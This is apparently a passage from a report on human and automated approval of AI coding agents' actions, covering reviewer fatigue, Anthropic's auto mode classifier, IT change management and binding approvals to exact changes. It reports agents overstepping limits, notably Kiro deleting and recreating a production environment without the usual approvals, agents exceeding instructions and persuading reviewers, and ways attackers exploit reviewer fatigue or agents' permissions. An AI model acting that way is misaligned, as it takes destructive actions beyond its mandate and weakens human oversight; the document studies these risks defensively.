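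Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests in a session where every second request was forbidden. Real reviewers see far fewer bad requests and have less reason to expect one. But the volunteers had no data of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful.

A combined sentence also depends on the program that writes it. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its sentences would probably miss the rest, because nothing on the screen would point to them.

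### One dangerous command among many prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which is a second language model, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

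The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, auto mode's classifier and a person clicking through prompts would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

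Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may reflect which testers got that far, because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear.

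Anthropic, which makes the classifier, ran the study in an artificial setting. The testers had nothing to lose, so they had less reason to read a prompt than somebody working on their own database. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, so we don't know how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked. The testers were also judging single commands, the least informative kind of request. The 13.6% is good evidence against relying on long series of such prompts, but it doesn't show how well an administrator would judge one complete diff with test results.

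### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people think harder about plans. It doesn't show that they find more of the mistakes, because people also reject plans for other reasons. They may prefer a different approach, or realise from the plan that they asked for the wrong thing.

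A detection rate counts only faulty requests and measures how many of them the reviewer stops. If p is the share of requests that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the share of good requests that the reviewer rejects, then the overall rejection rate is

$$r = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

The share of permission prompts that a user rejects doesn't show whether they catch the dangerous commands. Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command. A user who blocks every dangerous command and 2% of the harmless ones rejects about 3% of all prompts. So does a user who blocks none of the dangerous commands and 3% of the harmless ones.

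Measuring d requires knowing which requests are faulty. Anthropic knew because it had planted them. A company that stages its agents' changes can do the same at little risk by occasionally putting a known fault into a proposed change, setting the release service to refuse that change, and recording whether the reviewer stops it.

### Habituated reviewers or better agents

Code reviewers see a diff, which gives them more to work with than Anthropic's testers had, but their attention may also decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in public GitHub projects over seven months in 2025. It sorts their 11,429 reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

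| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. The approval rate rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

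Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, meaning that reviewers began to look less closely after approving many changes without trouble. The main rival explanation is that the agents improved. All four agents in the comparison received updates during 2025, and reviewers could reasonably approve better code more often.

Some of the evidence for habituation fits equally well with agents having improved. In the same projects, reviewers' approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This rules out reviewers becoming more lenient overall, but it is also consistent with agents having improved while people did not. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but they may have done so because better code gave them less to comment on.

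A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas an improvement in the agents should show up as an effect of date. But each reviewer's experience grows with time, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, which is very few for separating the two effects.

The typical wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a longer queue, since reviewers who were reading more slowly would probably not have commented less. They acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so although approvals rose and comments fell, their study does not show that reviewers let more faults through.

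### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If attention runs out, a safeguard that sends more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A guard program gives each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. It allows actions below a chosen score and sends the others to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ requests, the chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

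$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 100% of dangerous requests among the first 25, but that rate falls to 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Requests before tiring | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer gets everything |
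|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan calls this a modelling result, because the advantage of sending the reviewer fewer actions follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires. No human reviewers took part. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The safest shares to send for review are high because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the safest share would presumably be much lower.

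The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a C of 25, the attack has a 40% chance of succeeding with only 50 routine actions. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A model playing three roles is a poor substitute for three people, but before measuring how well its reviewers perform, a company would be wise to agree on which changes they should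 stop.

### What developers say about their own approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific, and discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated or careless.

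The survey covered seven kinds of agent action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who inspected diffs approved some actions more carefully, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful developers are more likely both to inspect diffs and to take care over approvals.

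Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the lax approval came first, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents would be enough to make them review carefully.

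These habits are self-reported, and most respondents lived in the United States. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is sensible, so the 64% measures how common the habit is, not how many dangerous actions people let through.

### Automatic approval or fewer decisions for people

Anthropic argues for automatic approval largely on the basis of what users do without it. By its count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026.

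It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to affect a production system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

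A classifier makes mistakes that a well-informed person might not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to tidy a pull request doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

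Anthropic also withheld the results of tool calls from the classifier so that hostile text in them couldn't influence it. In the shop, such a classifier could see the command that raises the limit to 300, but not the output that shows 2 gigabytes of free memory.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026; not the Yan who built the transactional sandbox). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some set standing rules in advance.

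The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants with standing rules had mostly chosen "ask" and then approved the overreach when asked. The published counts imply that individual approval blocked about 60% of the overreach and the model about 54%. That gap is small and very different from the one Anthropic found. A likely reason is that Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, more than a third of them bad, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad request in a long series.

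Both sides have a point, because they describe different decisions. An agent preparing the orders change may run 60 commands in the sandbox, and isolation and a classifier can handle those. The administrator then makes one decision, whether to promote the change, and has time to read it first.

Anthropic's own advice is compatible with this. In the post that made auto mode the default, it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the March post, it likewise warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such changes. Del Rosario and colleagues also match oversight to risk. They would let agents do low-risk work alone, have people approve particular steps when an action is irreversible, and reserve expert review of the whole plan for critical systems.

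None of these studies tested that arrangement directly. Hossain and colleagues come closest, but their participants made only 12 decisions each, on simulated requests. Fewer decisions can also mean that each one covers more changes, and 55% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review. A team should therefore group an agent's work by purpose. If the agent proposes encrypting the orders database while raising its limit, the encryption belongs in a separate request.

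### What a good approval request contains

Hossain and colleagues built their screen on four principles: quote the user's instructions, show the exact action, state the combined effect, and link every claim to its evidence. They also mark where evidence is missing. Their list doesn't include test results or a way to undo the change, but a production change needs both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people deciding on permissions care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

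For the orders database, a request with all these parts could look like this:

```
ASKED FOR      "Stop the time-outs. Raise the connection limit from
               100 to 300, add an index and tell the support team."
CHANGES        Connection limit: 100 -> 300
               New index on the orders table
               Notice to the support team (held until checks pass)
NOT ASKED FOR  Nothing
EFFECT         The database restarts. Orders stop for about a minute.
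TESTED         Order search: 900 ms -> 40 ms, on 20 million rows
               Connections open at the same time: 5
NOT TESTED     More than 5 connections
               Memory needed for 300: 3 GB. Free on live server: 2 GB
WAY BACK       Restore the old file and restart (tested: 1 minute)
               Drop the index (tested under load)
               Customers who gave up in the meantime may not return
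EVIDENCE       Diff, test log, live memory reading
```

The administrator can find the memory shortage in a few seconds by reading the "not tested" part. If the request listed only successful tests, the same change would look ready. The form should therefore have a fixed place for each important check, such as a test at peak load, so that a check nobody ran leaves a visible gap.

The "Asked for" line should contain the user's own words, because an agent's summary may leave out a restriction. Changes beyond the request should have their own line, "Not asked for", since 51% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues named such changes among their reasons for stepping in. The harness or the release service should fill in the changes and test results from its own records, and the approval should apply only to the exact version on the screen.

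Reviewers should see the agent's explanation of why the change is safe last, if at all. Anthropic removes such explanations from its classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse. People may be just as easy to persuade. Grigorev's agent persuaded him with a one-sentence explanation.

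The administrator also needs an option besides "approve" and "reject". With only those two, someone with a small doubt may approve to avoid holding up the work. A third option could return the request to the agent with a question, such as whether a limit of 180 connections would stop the time-outs. By the shop's own figures, 180 connections would need 1.8 gigabytes, which the server has, and the agent could test that limit in the sandbox before asking again.

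## How agents' proposals fit IT change management

A good approval request helps an administrator decide on a single change. A company with many systems also has to keep two teams from restarting connected systems on the same evening, warn people whose work a change will interrupt, and be able to show an auditor later who approved it. IT departments do this through change management, which centers on the change request, a formal record in which the department describes, assesses, approves and closes a change.

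### The life of a change request

A change request usually goes through six stages:

1. Record. Somebody opens the request, describes the change and gives the reason for it.
2. Assess. The people responsible for the system work out what else the change could affect and how much harm a failure would do.
3. Approve. A person or a board accepts the request, rejects it or sends it back.
4. Schedule. A change manager chooses a time that doesn't clash with other changes.
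5. Implement. A person or a program makes the change.
6. Review and close. Somebody checks the result, notes it in the request and updates the company's records of its systems.

An agent's work in the sandbox provides material for recording and assessing its proposed change. Promotion comes after approval, so the release service should fetch a change only if it finds an approved request for that exact version.

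Many IT departments sort changes into three classes, which come from ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services:

| Class | Who approves it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Somebody approves the procedure once, and staff may then repeat it | Adding a new employee to the help desk |
| Normal | A person or board approves each change beforehand | Raising the connection limit, because the database has to restart |
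| Emergency | One or two people on call decide quickly, and the full record follows | Restoring the old limit while the database keeps running out of memory |

Standard changes are approved in advance, so nobody has to wait. That makes sense only if the procedure is the same each time, which it isn't when an agent writes a new script for every task. An organization could instead approve one script for creating an index and let the agent fill in the table and column. The agent shouldn't choose the class of its own change. The release service can assign it from the change itself, for example by treating any change that restarts a database as at least a normal change.

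### Boards and dependency records

A change advisory board brings together people from different departments to review the riskier change requests. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must use, published by the US standards agency NIST, mentions such boards. Some boards meet rarely. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) requires its board to meet at least once a month. The board must include security and privacy staff for all but the least sensitive systems.

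Reviewers check what a change could affect in a configuration management database, which records the company's systems and their dependencies. In the shop, it might show that the checkout and the monthly sales report use the orders database. If somebody connected the warehouse's packing program last year and didn't record it, an agent that relies on these records will leave the warehouse out of its analysis, and the packers will get no warning before the restart freezes their screens. NIST notes that developers don't always know which business processes depend on a system.

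The agent can look for gaps in the record of dependencies by comparing it with the programs now connected to the live database. This would reveal a packing program that is running at the time, but not a report that runs once a month. If the agent finds a missing dependency, it should add it as provisional, because a wrong entry would mislead everyone who later relies on the record.

### A completed request for the orders database

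Suppose the shop has moved the orders database to a server with enough memory, so the limit can rise to 300 after all. The request might look like this:

| Part | Entry | What the agent can draft | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Raise the limit from 100 to 300, add an index, then tell the support team | The description, from the diff | Administrator: it matches what the shop asked for |
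| Reason | Orders time out at busy hours | The figures, from monitoring | Head of sales: it is worth an interruption |
| Class | Normal | Nothing | Change manager, who wrote the rules for assigning classes |
| Systems affected | Checkout, sales report, warehouse | A list, from the dependency record and live connections | The owner of each system |
| Risk | Orders stop for about a minute; more connections may slow other queries | What could go wrong | Administrator: the risk is acceptable |
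| Test results | 300 connections open for an hour without errors | Nothing; the harness copies them from its log | Administrator: the test resembled the busy hour |
| Backout plan | Restore the old file and restart; drop the index | The steps | Administrator: somebody has rehearsed them |
| Time | Tuesday, 4 a.m. | A suggestion, from traffic figures | Change manager |
| Approval | Name, date and exact version | Nothing | The person named |
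| Outcome | Left blank until the checks finish | A summary of the readings | Administrator |

The agent can do most of the writing, which people tend to rush. The last column is still necessary because an agent can't accept a risk on the company's behalf or be held accountable for a bad decision.

Auditors often require that somebody other than the author approve a change, so that no one person controls it from start to finish. An agent makes this rule easy to evade, because an employee can tell the agent what to change and then approve the result. The author and the approver then have different names, but one person has controlled the whole change. The approver should be somebody other than the employee who gave the agent the task.

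### A drafting agent and a ledger of commands

ServiceNow makes software in which many IT departments keep their change requests. ServiceNow's *Change request plans AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes implementation plans, backout plans, test plans, justifications, and risk and impact analyses. It works in six steps:

1. It fetches the details of the change request.
2. It generates all the plans.
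3. It shows the user one plan and asks whether to proceed.
4. If the user comments, it revises the plan.
5. When the user approves, it saves that plan to the change request.
6. It moves on to the next plan until none remain.

The user's approval keeps unread drafts out of the record, but it covers only the text, so somebody still has to decide whether the company should make the change. There is also a small risk that a correction to the implementation plan will leave the backout plan describing the earlier version, because the agent generates all the plans first. The user should reread all the plans together at the end.

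ServiceNow lists three tools for the agent, which fetch the request, generate the plans and save them. None of them runs a test. The agent can write a convincing backout plan for the orders database that nobody has tried, such as "drop the new index and restore the previous configuration". Only a rehearsal would show that the drop is too slow at a busy hour, or that nobody kept the previous configuration. The request should therefore have a separate field for the date and result of the last rehearsal, and the agent shouldn't be able to fill it in.

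The security software company Wazuh controls changes at the level of individual commands. Its agent can change a machine only by running shell commands with full administrator privileges, an ability that is off by default. Wazuh's *Changes and approvals* describes three modes for handling these commands and a ledger that lists them. In read-only mode, the system blocks any command that would change something. In manual mode, the agent stops and the command waits in the ledger until an administrator approves or dismisses it. In auto mode, the command runs immediately and the ledger records it. The software around the agent, not the agent, determines which commands count as changes.

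| | ServiceNow's agent | Wazuh's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | The text of a plan | One exact command on one named machine |
| What approval does | Saves the text to the change request | Runs the command |
| Way back | A written backout plan | An undo that the agent states before the command runs |

Wazuh's approval is harder to misapply, because the system runs exactly the command on the screen and only on that machine. But the administrator sees only a command, and in manual mode it hasn't been tested on a copy. A company could combine the two approaches by attaching the exact command to a change request that also includes the reason, the test results and the backout plan.

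If a command fails or times out in Wazuh, the ledger doesn't offer an undo, because the change may be half finished and the undo was written for a complete one. The administrator has to check the machine first. The ledger may be less helpful to auditors, because it identifies the requester as a run of the agent, not as a person, and they have to look up who started that run. It also omits refused commands, so auditors won't see an agent's repeated attempts to do something forbidden.

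### What NIST requires

In the control catalogue's group of configuration management requirements, CM-3 covers change control and CM-4 covers impact analysis. Numbers in brackets mark additions to them. Federal agencies rate each system low, moderate or high according to how much harm a security failure would do. CSF Tools' *CM-3* and Open Security Architecture's *CM-04 Impact Analyses* list the ratings at which most of these requirements apply, and the rating for CM-3 itself comes from the U.S. Department of Education.

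| Control | What the organisation must do | Applies to systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Decide which changes need control; approve or reject each with its security and privacy effects in mind; keep records; monitor the process | Moderate, high |
| CM-3(1) | Use software that requests approval, points out overdue decisions and blocks changes until approval arrives | High |
| CM-3(2) | Test, validate and document a change before finalising it | Moderate, high |
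| CM-4 | Analyse the security and privacy effects before making a change | Low, moderate, high |
| CM-4(1) | Analyse the change in a separate test environment | High |
| CM-4(2) | Check afterwards that the affected safeguards still work | Moderate, high |

Staging fits these requirements well. The release service does the blocking that CM-3(1) requires, and the staging environment can serve as the separate test environment. NIST allows physical or logical separation, but the separation must keep test activity from affecting live systems and live information from reaching the test environment by accident. An unmasked branch of the orders database would be hard to reconcile with the second condition unless someone had deliberately decided to put customers' data there.

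Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee a realistic test. CM-4(1) is meant to find security and privacy problems, including deliberate sabotage, so a test server that never opens more than five connections could satisfy it. The test environment is mandatory only for systems rated high. For a moderate system, CM-3(2) requires a test but doesn't specify where it takes place.

NIST wrote these controls with people in mind. In its notes on CM-4, it expects staff with the right skills to conduct the impact analysis, so a qualified person needs to adopt an agent's draft as their own. Under its notes on CM-5, a related control on access, only "qualified and authorized individuals" may start changes. That wording leaves unclear whether an agent with its own login may start one. NIST (2025) does not list CM-3, CM-4 or CM-5 among the controls affected by the catalogue's most recent release.

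NIST plans to address agents through overlays, which adapt the general controls to a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes both kinds of system as acting with limited human supervision. As of its last update on October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed the agent overlays as proposals. The only overlay with even an outline to download was the one for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The October update changed the project's name because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, organisations have to work out for themselves how the controls apply to agents.

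### The six-agency guidance of May 2026

Cyber security agencies have given more direct advice. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on May 1.

On human approval, the agencies recommend that:

- the people who design or operate a system decide when an action needs approval, and don't leave that decision to the agent;
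- agents take no high-impact action without a person's prior approval;
- people review actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records;
- requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them.

The agencies also recommend classifying each action by its likely impact, its probability of going wrong and its reversibility. They say people should be able to interrupt a task while it runs, and to audit and reverse it afterwards. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They don't explain how to make a particular action reversible, which is often the difficult part. Their one specific recommendation on rollback is about returning the agent itself to an earlier, reliable version.

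The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out any use of an agent on the orders database. But drafting a change in a sandbox is much less risky than applying it, so a company could reasonably let an agent draft changes that it would never let the agent apply. The agencies don't make this argument, and a cautious organisation might still object that a persuasive but faulty draft can harm an important system.

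One of their examples shows why a change request should cover only what the requester is allowed to ask for. An agent has permission to install security patches across a company. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to delete logs, even though the employee doesn't. If the agent had to submit a change request, the deletion would appear as a separate change, and a reviewer could ask why a patch requires it.

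### Changes to the agent itself

An agent proposes changes to other systems, but a company also changes the agent itself, by rewriting its instructions, giving it a new tool or replacing its language model. Changes to the agent need their own requests, because a mistake in the agent can affect everything it later drafts.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, proposes three risk tiers for such changes in AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*:

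| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small changes of wording in the instructions, logging settings | Automatic tests |
| Medium | A new tool connection, restructured instructions, model settings | Automatic tests and a colleague's review |
| High | More autonomy, a new category of tools, a new model, altered safety limits | Automatic tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

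This table covers changes to the agent, so it shouldn't be used to rate the changes the agent proposes. The settings adjustments it lists as medium risk are to the model's settings, and don't include raising a database's connection limit. The risk of a database change depends on the database and the people who use it. Even for changes to the agent, assigning the low tier takes some judgement, because it is hard to know in advance that a small change of wording won't alter the agent's behaviour.

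AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* adds business impact as a second criterion for reviewing changes. A new tool that affects legal compliance gets a full review, while a rewording with no business effect passes review quickly.

Changing an agent can undermine approvals based on its past performance. Suppose a company lets an agent create indexes as a standard change, approved in advance, because it has already created 200 without trouble. If the company then replaces the model, those 200 successes are weak evidence of how the new one will perform, and the advance approval should lapse until the new agent has a record of its own. To make this possible, each change request should state which version of the agent drafted it, and the configuration database should list the agent along with its model, instructions, tools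 and permissions.

### Whether approval boards prevent failures

DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, found in its 2019 report that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release their work in large batches, which are riskier. It recommends review by a colleague during development, supported by automatic tests and monitoring.

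The book *Accelerate* had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* says the book drew on surveys from 2014 to 2017. A UK regulator also questioned what boards achieve, reporting that they approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed and that some rejected none during 2019. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reproduces the passage. But an approval rate, like the rejection rate for permission prompts, doesn't show how many faulty changes got through. People may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them.

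Forrester's *The New Change Management* replies that the research compares central approval with local approval and doesn't show that companies can do without change control. Forrester's survey found a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability. But it found no benefit from sending every change to a board, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

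All these findings are correlations, and failures could be leading companies to set up boards rather than the reverse. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Companies with unreliable systems would then tend to have more boards, which could hide any good the boards do. The delay is easier to attribute to the boards, since a change that needs approval at a monthly meeting has to wait for that meeting.

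The surveys also predate agents that draft changes in large numbers. If an organization's agents raise its changes from 1,000 to 5,000 a year, a monthly board that reviews them all will have about 417 to review at each meeting, which would take almost 14 hours at two minutes each. Review by colleagues would also be harder to sustain, because it relies on people having time to read the changes. It is more practical to send fewer changes to the board or to colleagues.

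DORA would keep the board for coordinating teams, improving the process and weighing business risks. For agents, the board could decide which procedures count as standard, which changes always need human approval, and what record of success an agent needs before the board loosens those rules. It would then spend its monthly meeting reviewing a sample of the agent's changes and every failure, which would be more useful than reading 417 requests.

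### Emergency repairs

Waiting for approval can itself do harm. If orders fail on a Saturday night and the administrator takes 15 minutes to answer the phone, the shop loses 15 minutes of sales even if the agent had the right repair ready at once. Whether to wait depends on how much the review is likely to save. Let p be the chance that the repair is faulty, d the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss a faulty repair would cause, c the cost of the outage per minute and t the minutes spent waiting. Ignoring good repairs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, waiting is worthwhile when

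$$p\,d\,L > c\,t$$

Suppose the outage costs \$200 a minute, so waiting costs \$3,000. One repair in ten is faulty, and the reviewer catches 60% of those.

| Repair | Loss if faulty | Expected saving from review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the web server | \$5,000 | \$300 | Let the agent act |
| Restore last night's copy over the live database | \$500,000 | \$30,000 | Wait for a person |

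The figures are invented, but the result depends mainly on L, which is easier to estimate than the agent's error rate. Before an incident, a company can decide which repairs have a small enough worst case and approve them. For the shop, these might include restarting a web server and restoring the previous configuration file. The release service should allow each repair only once before it calls somebody, because an agent that restarts a server every ten minutes may be hiding the real fault.

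The six agencies advise that agents should by default stop and alert a person when uncertain. This is sensible for a routine change, which can wait. During an outage, stopping leaves customers without the service, so the alert has to reach somebody. For high-risk changes to agents, AWS suggests passing the request to a backup approver if the first one doesn't respond. This suits emergency repairs just as well.

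An agent told to restore service quickly may choose a harmful shortcut. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The U.S. Department of Education requires an evaluation of security effects even for emergency changes. For a major change, it also requires an independent risk assessment, which can be done after the repair.

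If the ordinary process is too slow, people will treat ordinary changes as emergencies or bypass the process. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough for emergencies. Staging can partly achieve this, because the release service can open the change request and attach the diff and test log within seconds, so only the decision takes time. After an emergency repair, the service should also open a request to update the configuration files, or the next ordinary change may undo the repair.

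### The AWS outage of December 2025

A reported outage at AWS shows how an agent can bypass a formal approval rule. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, engineers had let AWS's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon coding assistant. The Decoder quotes one senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

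Amazon replied publicly the next day, blaming user error in the form of a role with the wrong permissions. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. The Financial Times nevertheless repeated in a later article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that AWS had suffered at least two such incidents.

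The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account doesn't rule out that a badly configured role made this possible. Amazon and the newspaper disagree about which of these to call the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment. But an engineer asked to make a smaller change might have been less likely to choose deletion, and neither account includes evidence about this.

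Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which carries The Verge's report, says that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes before it puts them into effect. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, so it could act without those approvals. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. If the agent had had a separate identity, as in the shop, a mistake in an engineer's permissions would not have given it the power to delete anything.

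## Applying an approved change to production

Suppose the administrator approves the orders change at 3 p.m. on Monday, and the release service is scheduled to apply it at 4 a.m. on Tuesday. In those 13 hours, the agent may revise its draft, or a colleague may alter the live database. Either way, the release service could make a change that the administrator never reviewed.

A file or a service's reply can change after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks where this could happen. They rewrote prompts, monitored the data for changes, and merged tools so that a check and the action relying on it ran together. Using all three measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%, so the program that applies an approved change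 needs its own checks.

### Tying an approval to one exact change

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing 300 to 3,000 in the file produces a different code. The shop's approval includes the fingerprint of the whole package: the index script, the new setting, the name of the database, the order of the steps and the instructions for undoing the change. If the agent edits any of these afterwards, the codes no longer match and the administrator has to approve the package again. The release service should compute the fingerprint from the same copy it runs, because the agent could alter the package between two downloads.

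The approval also needs an expiry time and a limit of one use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that expiry alone is not enough, since a permission can outlast its task. An agent could use an unexpired refund approval to pay the customer twice. When expiry times are very short, people get tired of renewing approvals and start granting broad ones. In the shop, the approval lapses at 6 a.m., two hours after the planned start.

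*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to its source, the current state, one version of the plan, an expiry time and a single use. When the researchers removed the single-use rule, a repeated request took effect a second time in all 20 trials. When they removed the link to the checked content, an invoice approved as "paid" could then be saved as "cancelled", again in all 20. The complete system stopped all of these attempts. The researchers designed the cases to trigger each fault, so the results show what each protection does, but not how often a company would need it.

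### Detecting a changed starting state

An approved draft can be intact but wrong because the database has since changed. Terraform has a partial check for this. According to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a saved plan contains an identifier for Terraform's record and a number that rises with each version of that record. Terraform applies the plan only if both match the current record exactly.

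This check is too strict because any update to the record invalidates the plan, even one that concerns an unrelated server. It also misses changes made outside Terraform. If a colleague alters the database through Amazon's website, Terraform's record stays the same, so the numbers still match. The check is skipped entirely if the shop's release service runs "apply" without naming the saved plan, because Terraform then computes a new plan that the administrator hasn't approved.

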